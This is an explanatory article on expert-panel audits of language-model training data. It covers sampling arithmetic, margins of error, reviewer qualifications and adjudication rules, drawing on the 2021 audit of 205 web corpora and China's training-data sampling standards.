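# Expert-panel audits of AI training data for factual errors, translation bias and hate speech

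## What an expert-panel audit is

An expert-panel audit is a planned review of part of a dataset used to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model learns first from a very large general collection of text (pretraining) and then, usually, from smaller sets of instructions and answers (fine-tuning). In an audit, a small group of people who know the relevant subject, language or community read a sample of the data, record faults according to a written rule, and estimate from it how common each fault is in the whole dataset. The dataset's makers may do this before release, or outside critics may do it afterwards.

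An item is the unit a reviewer judges, such as a sentence, a document, or a question with its answer. A defect is a fault that reviewers must record under the audit's rules. A clumsy sentence is a defect only if the rules list clumsiness, so two audits with different rules can report very different totals for the same data, even if neither made a mistake.

### Four kinds of training data

Which faults are worth listing depends a good deal on where the text came from.

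Most pretraining data is text crawled from the web. Crawlers copy public web pages, and other software extracts the text, guesses its language and removes duplicates. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection, with about 29 billion documents in almost 200 languages. People who read samples of it found menus and truncated fragments mixed into the prose, word lists written for search engines, a little pornography, and text in the wrong language, including a Bosnian part that was mostly Serbian.

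Crowd-written text comes from many people, paid or volunteer, who write to order. People make recognisable kinds of errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. These come from professional journalism, not crowd work, but they are a good record of human mistakes, such as writing two tons for twenty thousand, barrels for gallons, or a name with the wrong character of the same sound. Crowd workers now also paste in machine output. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they took to be written by a language model, and six of the 44 had kept such answers in the data without any special treatment.

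Machine-generated text comes from a language model, which either writes from scratch or rewrites an existing document. Its factual errors typically look more plausible. When Iwamoto and his co-authors applied their categories to wrong answers from language models, they found errors such as one former prime minister in place of another, or a wrong number with the right number of digits, but almost no unit errors or misplaced zeros. Factual errors can be common in machine-generated text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) had a language model judge 10,000 documents from each of three sources, and it found factual errors in 1.8% of the real documents, against 15.1% and 8.7% of those from two synthetic sets. The model classed about a third of each set as neither true nor false, so the gap is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Rewriting can also introduce errors. *Where Does the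 Signal Live?* (2026) reports a check of 501 machine-rewritten medical texts, some of which contained invented clinical details or turned a hedged statement into a confident one. *It's All Training* (2026) points out that a model that learns from another model's text picks up its falsehoods too.

Machine-translated text is used as training data for languages with little writing online. A translation can change the meaning, and even a correct one tends to carry translationese, traits that mark a text as translated, such as simpler wording and sentence patterns from the source language. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small English models on text translated from 24 languages, and all of them predicted native English worse than a model trained on native English. Translation bias is the broader term for a systematic shift in content, viewpoint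 or style that comes from translating data instead of writing it in the target language.

The four kinds are no longer separate. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, report that machine translations already made up a large fraction of the web text in languages that have little of it. A crawl can therefore have the faults of all four kinds without its label showing them.

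### One paragraph through an audit

In an invented example, a model writes an English paragraph about the Anglo-Zanzibar War of 27 August 1896, and a second model translates it into Swahili for a training set. According to the paragraph, Hamoud bin Mohammed refused to leave the palace, a British ultimatum ran out at nine in the morning, and warships then opened fire. The man in the palace was Khalid bin Barghash; the British installed Hamoud as sultan afterwards. The hour is correct in the English, but the Swahili translation gives it as *saa tisa*, literally "hour nine", which Swahili speakers will take to mean three in the afternoon because they count the hours from dawn. The correct translation is *saa tatu*, "hour three".

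The auditors draw this paragraph at random, with 399 others, from the Swahili part of the dataset. Each part that auditors sample and report on separately is called a stratum. They report languages separately because an average can hide poor results in one of them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined the documentation of multilingual safety datasets one language at a time. They found a case where a translation pipeline's Hausa output fell below the pipeline's own quality threshold, while Swahili output from the same steps comfortably exceeded it.

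Two reviewers read the paragraph without seeing each other's answers. Both use a rubric, a set of written categories and instructions for judging an item. Reviewers apply a vague rubric inconsistently. In the HPLT 3.0 inspection, one Czech reader marked 34% of texts as unnatural and another marked 1%. In the Zanzibar case, the first reviewer, a historian of East Africa who reads Swahili, codes both the name and the hour as factual errors. The second, a translator, codes the hour as a mistranslation and accepts the name because it reads well.

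Someone must then adjudicate, which means turning conflicting judgements into one recorded verdict. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes the usual procedures: a skilled person decides each case, the majority wins, or a statistical model gives more weight to reviewers with a better record. Here two reviewers disagree and there is no majority, so a third checks the English original. It already names the wrong sultan, which is a factual error, but it gives the correct hour, so *saa tisa* is a mistranslation. Without the original, she could have shown that the Swahili was false but could hardly have told which of the two models introduced each error. This is a good reason to keep translated text linked to its source, as NVIDIA and AI4Bharat did for the 2.44 billion translated documents described in *Scaling Synthetic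 Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026).

The auditors then count the paragraph once under each heading, and somebody corrects or removes it. Correcting one paragraph among millions does very little, but identifying the pattern behind the error may be much more useful. If the translation model regularly translates clock times word for word, a search for *saa* will find all the other paragraphs that need checking.

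### Hits, misses and false alarms

What the auditors want to know is prevalence, the true share of items in the dataset with a given defect. What they have is a pile of verdicts, some of them wrong. Suppose that someone knew the truth about factual errors in all 400 Swahili paragraphs and could compare it with the panel's final verdicts:

| | Panel flags it | Panel passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
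| Paragraph has a factual error | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Paragraph is sound | 14 (false alarms) | 336 (correct passes) | 350 |

Sensitivity is the share of defective items that reviewers flag, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound items that they pass, here 336 out of 350, or 96%. The panel flagged 54 paragraphs, or 13.5% of the sample, which is close to the true defect rate of 12.5% partly by luck, because the 10 misses and 14 false alarms nearly cancel.

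The same panel's estimate would be less accurate for a rarer defect. If only 4 of the 400 paragraphs were defective, the panel would flag about 3 of them along with about 16 sound ones, and report a rate near 5% when the true rate is 1%. This problem affects any count of something uncommon, such as hate speech in an ordinary web corpus. It also affects counts made by software. For the years before 2022, when the web held hardly any AI-written text, the main detector used by Visokay and colleagues flagged a share of pages well above their final estimate, which corrects for both kinds of error and also weights the sample to match the web. Even a panel that made no errors would leave some uncertainty, because it would have read only 400 paragraphs.

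### Neighbours of the audit

Labellers and auditors both read items and assign categories. A labeller's categories become part of the data, such as "positive" for a review or "abusive" for a comment, while an auditor judges what others have already made. A project does both jobs when it checks its own labels. Klie and colleagues strongly recommend that projects end with such a check, inspecting a subset of the finished dataset and dividing the number of errors by the number of items inspected. Only 18% of the human-annotated datasets in their survey came with an error rate of this kind.

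Automatic filtering has the advantage of covering every item. In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) made 9.5 million training examples in English and 13 Indian languages. They judged it infeasible to validate them all by hand, so they ran two filters, one to check that the text was in the right language and one to check that it wasn't too repetitive. Both are sensible checks, but neither would detect a factual error such as naming the wrong sultan. So the team also had native speakers score a sample of 2,000 items from 0 to 2.

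Automated filters can pass text that makes no sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) follows the output of Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. One maze page turned up in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining corpus. It contained phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. That classification was correct, but the filter does not check whether the text makes sense. This was a single page in a search of more than 443 million documents, and a reconstruction of FineWeb's filtering removed 97% of the archived maze pages.

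A third related method is to train a model on the data and test it. This was long the usual measure of quality for web crawls, as Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) noted in *Quality at a Glance*, an early and influential audit. The HPLT 3.0 team used it alongside filtering and human inspection, training models on its own data and on three other collections to compare them. Such a test can measure whether a defect harms the model, which no reader can do by inspecting the data. Kunz, for example, found a penalty for translated text. But a test score does not identify the bad items, and the test may have the same defect as the data, because many languages have only translated test questions. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a model that has learned translationese is then "certified by data exhibiting the same regularities". A Swahili reader can notice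 awkward phrasing without relying on those test questions.

### What the result is for

An audit can inform a decision to release a dataset, repair it, filter it or document its faults, and it is much more useful if the auditors set the decision rule before they see the results. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), a collection in African languages, reviews sentences before accepting them. Another member of the language community checks every sentence, a linguist or language expert checks a random 10% of those that pass, and a sentence enters the dataset only once any objections to it are settled. *VAANI* (2026), a collection of recorded Indian speech, applies its rule to the whole set. If a supervisor finds problems in more than 10% of a random sample, the entire set goes back to additional experts. VAANI therefore uses the sample to judge the data nobody checked, whereas Thiomi's expert check stops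 only the bad sentences that the expert happens to see.

Outside critics have less power because they can publish their findings but cannot repair data they do not own. Kreutzer and her co-authors recommended filtering or documenting noisy corpora, and not releasing those that contain almost no text in the labelled language.

### Why panels are small

At one minute per document, reading the 29 billion documents of HPLT 3.0 would take about 240,000 working years. One minute is also an optimistic estimate for checking facts. *DoG-Instruct* (2023) checked 50 examples from each of several fine-tuning datasets against search results, which took about eight hours. Even fine-tuning datasets can be too large to read in full, as *Donkii* (2023) acknowledges about a collection of contributor-written prompts in which a manual inspection had found factual errors.

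Money would solve only part of this, because few people have the necessary knowledge and fewer still are available at short notice. The Zanzibar paragraph, for example, needed someone who knew the history and could also read Swahili. The HPLT 3.0 team inspected between 50 and 1,000 documents per language, depending on who was available. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on teaching African languages, used 100 items per language as a compromise between the work of checking and confidence in the data. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asia, a panel of 32 native speakers, large for this field, read 100 synthetic training examples each and rated 8.24% of them low in quality.

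Partly for these reasons, many of the best-documented expert audits concern test sets, the collections of questions on which developers score finished models. A test set may hold only a few thousand items, and one wrong answer key can change a ranking, so close reading is worthwhile. The error rates from such audits do not apply to training data, which other people made in other ways, but the evidence about how far reviewers agree, what they overlook and what qualified them does. Some papers are frank about those qualifications. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of factual questions, describes its "expert quality inspectors" as experts in languages and not in any academic subject.

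## Drawing the sample, and what a small sample can show

When a panel can read only a few hundred items out of many millions, how it chooses them limits what it can conclude from its count. In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, usually because a program numbers the items and picks numbers at random. The first 400 items in a file are a poor substitute because datasets often keep text in the order it arrived, so those items may come from a handful of websites.

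### The margin around a percentage

If reviewers find x defects in n randomly drawn items, their estimate of prevalence is p = x/n. A second draw would give a somewhat different figure, and the usual measure of how different is the 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way, the estimate lies within the margin of the true prevalence. If 50 of 100 items are defective, √(0.5 × 0.5/100) is 0.05, and 1.96 times that is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. The true prevalence could easily be 42% or 58%. With 400 items, the margin falls to about 5 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it always requires reading four times as many items. In the Swahili example, where the panel flagged 54 of 400 paragraphs, the estimate of 13.5% has a margin of 3.3 points. That margin covers only the chance variation from sampling,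 and the panel's own misses and false alarms are additional sources of error.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. A random 100 items from a billion are as informative as a random 100 from a million, and a correction is needed only when the auditors read a sizeable share of the dataset. Critics of an audit therefore have a weak objection if it covered only a tiny fraction of the data, and a better one if it took several items from each document. Paragraphs from one document tend to share an author, a translator and a set of faults, so the tenth paragraph adds less information than the first. If auditors take m items from each document, and r is the correlation between items in the same document, a sample of n items is only as informative as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent items. For example, 400 paragraphs taken ten at a time from 40 documents, with r at 0.3, are as informative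 as about 108 independent paragraphs.

### When the panel finds nothing

The formula fails when the panel finds no defects, because it then gives a margin of zero, as if a clean sample proved that the dataset was clean. It is better to calculate the defect rate p at which a random sample of n items would have a 5% chance of containing no defects. Each item is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 100 items is therefore consistent with a defect rate of up to 3%, and a clean sample of 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. In a collection of 29 billion documents such as HPLT 3.0, 0.3% is 87 million documents.

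Solving the same equation for n shows that auditors must read n ≈ 3/p items to have a 95% chance of finding a defect at least once. If the defect occurs in one item out of 10,000, they must read about 30,000 items, which takes 500 hours at one minute per item. An auditor who reads 1,000 items has about a 90% chance of missing it.

| Items read | Margin if half are defective | Highest likely prevalence if none are | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 defect |
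|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% | 99% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.75% | 96% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% | 90% |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 points | 0.075% | 67% |
| 30,000 | ±0.6 points | 0.01% | 5% |

Finding a defect once also gives only a very rough estimate of how common it is. A single case in 30,000 items is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 1.2 million.

### Targeted and stratified samples

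When a defect is rare, as hate speech is in ordinary web text, auditors tend to use targeted sampling, looking where they expect to find it. They search for keywords, review items that a classifier scored as doubtful, or start with a source with a bad reputation. This is by far the quickest way to find examples, but the share of defects in a targeted sample is not an estimate of their prevalence in the dataset, because the auditors chose items that looked likely to be defective.

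Auditors can still estimate the total number of defects if they also sample the paragraphs the search didn't mark. Suppose a keyword search marks 10,000 paragraphs in a dataset of a million. The auditors read a random 300 of the marked paragraphs and find 90 defective, which implies about 3,000 defective paragraphs among those marked. They then read a random 300 of the other 990,000 and find no defects. By the rule of three, up to 1% of those could still be defective, or 9,900 paragraphs, more than three times the estimate for the marked ones. If the auditors reported only the 3,000, they could leave out most of the defective paragraphs without realising it.

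Splitting the data into marked and unmarked paragraphs and sampling each is already a simple form of stratified sampling. The auditors divide the dataset into strata, draw a random sample in each, and combine the results by weight:

overall prevalence = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + …

Here W is a stratum's share of the dataset and p is the defect rate found in it. Suppose a corpus is 90% English, 9% Hindi and 1% Swahili, with defects in 2%, 10% and 60% of items respectively. The overall prevalence is 3.3%. A simple random sample of 1,200 items would contain about 12 in Swahili, too few to estimate the rate precisely, since the margin of error on 60% of 12 items is about 28 points. If the auditors read 400 items in each language instead, the Swahili margin shrinks to 5 points, while the margin on the overall figure widens from 1.0 points to 1.3. They also have to weight each language's defect rate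 by its share of the corpus, because dividing the total number of defects by 1,200 would give an overall prevalence of 24%.

### The audit of 205 web corpora

Kreutzer and colleagues did the founding study of this kind on five public datasets built from web text. Three of them, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, pair sentences with their supposed translations. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, contain monolingual text. Each dataset is divided by language into parts that the team called corpora, and the team audited 205 of them.

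The reviewers were 51 volunteers from the language-technology community who together were proficient in about 70 languages. Someone proficient in one Slavic or Turkic language can often rate several. For each corpus, they sampled 100 random lines, ranging from a single word to a short paragraph, and one person coded each line. C meant correct, with sub-codes for very short text and for boilerplate such as reference numbers. X meant that both sentences in a pair were in the right languages but were not translations of each other. WL meant wrong language, and NL meant not language, such as a string of product codes. Volunteers flagged offensive and pornographic lines separately.

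The work took little time. A native English speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while a volunteer might need two hours, with dictionaries and web searches, for well-formed text in a language they did not know. In all, the team read about 21,000 lines out of more than 18 billion.

Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct lines in the sample, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were correct. When none of 100 sampled lines is correct, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the usable share. The count of 87 is less certain, because a corpus that scored 45% could well be slightly more than half correct. But many scored far below half. In CCAligned, Tagalog scored 13% and Javanese 5%, and Urdu in Latin letters scored 0.5%, although Urdu in its usual script scored 100%.

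The datasets had different kinds of errors. In WikiMatrix, about two thirds of the sentence pairs, averaged over languages, did not match in meaning, often because the two Wikipedia sentences had the same structure but stated different facts. For example, an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK was paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In CCAligned, 31% of lines were not natural language, and in 11 of its corpora more than a tenth of the text was pornographic. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

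Mislabelling is a problem for stratified sampling, which uses the labels to define the strata. The team found 83 corpora with non-standard or wrong language codes. Of these, 70 were in a sixth dataset, JW300, where 48 corpora carried the codes of sign languages. The supposed Zambian Sign Language corpus consisted of English sentences paired with copies of themselves, an error anyone could see by opening the file, without a statistical sample.

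### Two averages of the same verdicts

Models trained on these datasets had nevertheless done well in their makers' tests. Kreutzer and her co-authors explain the contrast partly by computing two averages, one that gives every language equal weight and one that weights each language by its number of sentences.

| Dataset | Correct, averaged over languages | Correct, averaged over sentences | Languages under half correct |
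|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |

For mC4, the same verdicts give 72% when averaged by language and 93% when pooled by sentence. English makes up 36% of the dataset's sentences, and the eight largest languages, all nearly perfect, make up more than 63%. The nine languages in which most lines were unusable therefore barely lower the pooled figure. Quality rose with corpus size in all five datasets, most clearly in mC4 (rank correlation 0.66), so pooling by sentence gives the least weight to the corpora that are likely to be worst.

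Both averages are valid. A developer who trains on mC4 as it comes, mostly on English and other large languages, will get text that is about 93% correct. The average over languages is closer to what a developer would get by picking a language from the audited list at random. A developer who wants a Shona model needs the Shona figure rather than either average, which is why audits should publish results by stratum even when the overall figure is good.

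### How far to trust 100 lines and one reader

For some corpora, the team had a second person who was not proficient in the language code the same lines as a proficient speaker. On OSCAR, the two agreed 98% of the time across all six codes. On CCAligned, they agreed 79% of the time on simply whether a line was correct, ranging from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara. Across all six codes, the paper's average for CCAligned is 66%, though the ten languages it lists average about 54%. The team took this agreement as strong evidence that good annotation is not limited to proficient speakers.

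Auditors who don't read a language seem able to spot gross faults in a corpus, but it is doubtful that they can judge finer ones. Anyone can see that a line of product codes is not Bambara, but only someone who reads Turkish can tell whether a fluent Turkish sentence means the same as its English partner. Wrong verdicts on one line in five could also shift a corpus's score by up to 20 points if all the mistakes were in the same direction. An outsider with a dictionary can therefore safely report that a corpus is very poor, but should be more cautious about certifying that one is good.

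The paper reports other limits. Most lines had only one rater, so for most corpora we can't tell how much a verdict depended on the rater. The team told volunteers to forgive translation mistakes if the gist survived, because it wanted an upper bound on quality. Stricter raters would have failed more corpora, which makes the low scores more convincing and the high scores less so. Volunteers disagreed about what counted as "short" or "boilerplate" and did not know how to handle closely related dialects. The rating scheme had no code for text that is correct but unnatural.

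The team sampled lines at random within each language but chose the languages deliberately. They took at least the ten smallest in each dataset, plus those for which they could find speakers. The audit therefore covered only about a quarter to a half of the languages in each dataset, with a bias towards those where problems were likely, so "87 of 205" does not mean that 42% of all web corpora are mostly unusable.

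Even so, the scores had some predictive value. The team compared them with the performance of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines, 0.66 with the number of sentences, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which is roughly the number of good sentences. With only 21 languages these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that one person's reading of a hundred lines can add information to a sentence count.

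The verdicts also served to test software that might have replaced the readers. One widely used language identifier reached an average precision of only 40.6% on the CCAligned sample. A stronger one, used to filter the mostly bad corpora, raised the median share of good pairs from 13.8% to 43.9% but discarded 77.5% of the good pairs. The Lingala corpus went from 8% to 80% correct but shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably too few to build anything with.

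Later audits have used different designs, and no standard has emerged. The HPLT 3.0 team read whole documents, and its sample sizes varied so much that the margin of error on a finding of 50% ranged from 3 points in the largest sample to 14 in the smallest. Closely related languages were still being confused with one another. The team also asked whether texts sounded natural, a category missing from the 2021 audit, but its readers' answers varied widely. Because the two audits used different units and questions, comparing their error rates cannot show whether web corpora have improved. Kreutzer and her co-authors also left out machine-generated text, which Thompson and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues later tried to measure.

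### An acceptance test with 4,000 items

China has set pass marks for samples of training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, required providers to draw at least 4,000 items at random from their whole training corpus and check them by hand. At least 96% had to pass. A second check used keywords and classifiers on at least 10% of the corpus, with a pass mark of 98%. Providers could do both checks themselves or hire an assessor, and they submitted a report of the results when they registered a service with the authorities.

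*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is based on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps both pass marks but applies the 4,000-item sample separately to text, images, audio and video. The method is in an appendix marked "for reference", while the main text requires providers to filter all their training data.

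An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, ethnic hatred, discrimination, breaches of copyright and invasions of privacy. "False and harmful information" is on the list, but inaccuracy alone counts only if it is gross and the service is sensitive, such as one providing medical or financial information. Mistranslation is not on the list. If a corpus labelled Shona actually contained harmless Kinyarwanda text, every item would pass.

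A sample of 4,000 items is ample for testing the pooled rate. The rule allows 160 failures. If 5% of a corpus were bad, the sample would contain about 200 failures, and the corpus would pass only about once in 500 tries.

The rule works less well when the bad items are concentrated in one part of the corpus. Suppose that one language makes up 1% of the text and that every item in it promotes ethnic hatred. A random sample of 4,000 items will include about 40 in that language, all of which will fail. The corpus will still pass if no more than about 120 of the other 3,960 items fail, or about 3%. The reviewers will have seen the problem about 40 times, but the rule does not require them to report it by language.

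The software check is stricter, but a dataset in which 1% of the material is entirely bad would still stay under the 2% limit if the software flagged no more than about 1% of the rest. The software may also miss bad material, because the standard doesn't require the keyword list to cover every language the service supports, as it does for the test questions used on a finished model.

A different clause could catch the language whose data is bad. Providers must assess each source of data before and after collecting it, and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". If the language came from a single website, that site would fail. But the standard counts a whole open-source dataset as one source. If the language made up 1% of a large multilingual dataset, its bad content would again have little effect on the overall percentage, much as happened with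 the worst languages in mC4. The standard also sets no minimum sample size for these checks.

A fix would take little extra reading. If half of a language's items are bad, ten random items will all be clean only about once in a thousand draws. Ten items from each of 100 languages come to 1,000, a quarter of the reading that the rule already requires for text. Samples this small would reveal a language with very bad data, but they would not measure a modest defect rate in any one language.

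### Police inspections in 2026

On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security described a year of inspections of registered AI models and services. According to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the bureau said that registration was an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It found that most operators still concentrated on stopping models from producing the wrong output and had few verifiable controls over how data moved and who used it. It also warned that if a firm cannot show it has carried out a written policy, that policy may count as evidence of poor management.

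Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that more than 60% of the inspected firms had problems with the sources, labelling or use of training data. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) gives the same figure in *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту*, and both accounts come from the bureau's own post. One leading developer, which the bureau did not name, had left the vetting and training of its outsourced labellers entirely to suppliers. Faisal adds that the bureau announced no penalties.

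The 60% is a share of firms, so it gives little indication of how much of their data is bad. A firm with clean data could be counted for keeping poor records, and neither account mentions the 4,000-item test. The bureau did not disclose how many firms it had inspected. A finding of 60% would have a margin of error of 21 percentage points with 20 firms and 5 with 400, but only if the police had picked the firms at random. If they started with firms they already suspected, the figure cannot be generalized to the 1,245 generative AI services that had completed registration by the end of October.

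## Choosing reviewers and writing the rubric

The sampling arithmetic assumes that reviewers can recognise defects in the items they read. The knowledge they need depends on the defect. Checking facts requires knowledge of the subject, and checking a translation requires full command of both languages. Judging hate speech requires membership or close knowledge of the targeted group, partly because outsiders misread how its members talk. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a finding that annotators who did not know African American English were more likely to label text written in it as racist.

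### Expert in one thing, blind in another

A reviewer can easily have one kind of knowledge that an item requires and lack another. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of "Not guilty on all counts", which a machine translated as *Inte skyldig på alla punkter*. Any Swede would understand that, and a reviewer without legal training might well pass it. The human translator wrote *Oskyldig på samtliga åtalspunkter*, which uses the legal term for counts of an indictment.

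Even "native speaker" can be too broad a qualification when a language has many dialects. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) found that annotators agreed less on more dialectal texts, most consistently when the majority had labelled the texts harmless or neutral. This is probably because a reader can spot an insult without understanding the whole sentence, but must understand all of it to be sure it contains none.

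Some projects look for people with both kinds of knowledge. For *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test set, two medical experts fluent in English and the target language reviewed each translated item. In *TLUE*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the work on a Tibetan test set. Language specialists and the research team corrected the machine translation, and subject experts then checked the legal, medical and scientific content. Dividing the work makes recruitment easier, but both groups could miss an error like the Swedish verdict, which takes both kinds of knowledge to spot.

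Published papers often give incomplete information about annotators' qualifications. The "expert annotators" in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) were three postgraduate students of language technology, a reasonable choice for checking software but not for checking history. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers reported the annotators' expertise in 86.5% of tasks, but their language proficiency in only 24.0% and any training in 18.7%.

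Cheaper reviewers can bias an audit in either direction. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a comparison covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), crowd workers preferred literal translations and ranked a freely paraphrased human version low, while professionals ranked it above every machine's output. Crowd workers would therefore probably report too few translation defects. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study in which amateurs labeled content as hate speech more often than experts did, even after both had training, so a crowd might report too much hate speech. Many practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regarded experts as the gold standard but lacked the money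 or time to use them regularly.

### One reader or several

When only one person reviews each item, nobody can tell whether a high rejection rate reflects bad data or strict reviewers. In *SynthBio*, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) had raters edit machine-written biographies of invented people, and the raters rejected 43% of 8,304 biographies as beyond repair. The team trained each rater with feedback and proofread the result, but could not measure agreement between raters because it assigned only one to each item. Stricter or more patient raters might have rejected a quite different share.

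A second reviewer can reveal differences in how experts score the same item. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two medical experts per language scored 300 translations for accuracy. They counted as agreeing on a translation if both scores were low, both middling or both high. They agreed on every Japanese translation but on only 53% of the Yoruba ones. With only one expert per language, the average Yoruba score would have looked as reliable as the Japanese one.

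Reading every item twice halves the number of items a panel can cover. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. But that study ranked translation systems against each other, and a strict reader who marks all systems down may leave their order unchanged. In an audit, the same strictness raises the measured defect rate. A sensible compromise is to assign one reader to most items and two to a random sample.

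That second reading also helps estimate how many disputes the single readings may have missed. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics doctoral students reviewed 250 questions that models had apparently answered wrongly, to decide whether the question, the grading or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions and disagreed on 56. At the same rate, a second reviewer would have disagreed with the first on about 15 of the 54 questions that had only one.

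Two or three readers and an adjudicator can usually settle a factual question such as the date of a war, but measuring how a community divides over an offensive joke takes many more people. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little improvement in its measure of polarisation beyond about 20 annotators per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated that allowing for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on another dataset. A three-person panel can apply a written definition of hate speech, but it is too small to represent public opinion.

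### Turning flags into a verdict

Suppose that three reviewers read the 400 Swahili paragraphs from the earlier example, 50 of which contain a factual error. Each reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 4% of the sound paragraphs, and their mistakes are independent. The flags would fall roughly like this:

| Reviewers who flag the paragraph | Defective paragraphs | Sound paragraphs |
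|---|---|---|
| All three | 26 | 0 |
| Two | 19 | 2 |
| One | 5 | 39 |
| None | 0 | 309 |

If one reviewer's flag is enough to count an item as a defect, the panel reports 91 defects, or 23%. If a majority must flag it, the panel reports 47, or 12%, and if every reviewer must, 26, or 6.5%. The true rate is 12.5%, so the majority rule works well here. Counting any flag catches every error but adds 41 false alarms, while requiring unanimity misses almost half the errors.

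Majority voting works less well when defects are hard to notice. If three reviewers each independently caught 30% of the errors, together they would catch 66%, but a majority would catch only 22%, fewer than one reviewer working alone.

Reviewers of long factual texts seem to miss errors much more often than they flag correct passages. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked the answers section by section. Among the 1,741 sections with at least two readers, the defect rate would be 23% if one reader's flag were enough, but 0.3%, or six sections, if every reader had to see an error. The team then sent 834 suspicious sections, including some that only a language model had flagged, to medical experts and professional fact-checkers. In 70% of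 the comparisons, the first reader had passed a section that the medical expert judged wrong, and the reverse happened in under 3%. The 70% is not a general miss rate, because the sections were already suspicious and the adjudicators saw the comments of whoever had flagged them. Even so, the imbalance is too large for a majority vote among the first readers to be safe.

By contrast, *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) cites a study of 25 people marking objects in aerial or satellite images, in which majority voting did better than independent expert review. Perhaps most annotators could see the objects once they looked, so voting mainly removed careless mistakes.

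For factual errors, it is better to send any item that a reader flags to an adjudicator, who decides whether the error is real. Auditors should also send the adjudicator some unflagged items, to find out what all the readers missed. Adjudicators' verdicts are also judgements, and they can differ. When Cecil and Freedman gave some sections to two adjudicators, pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% and pairs of fact-checkers on about two thirds. An alternative is to require a clear majority. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test set, required at least three expert votes with two-thirds in agreement.

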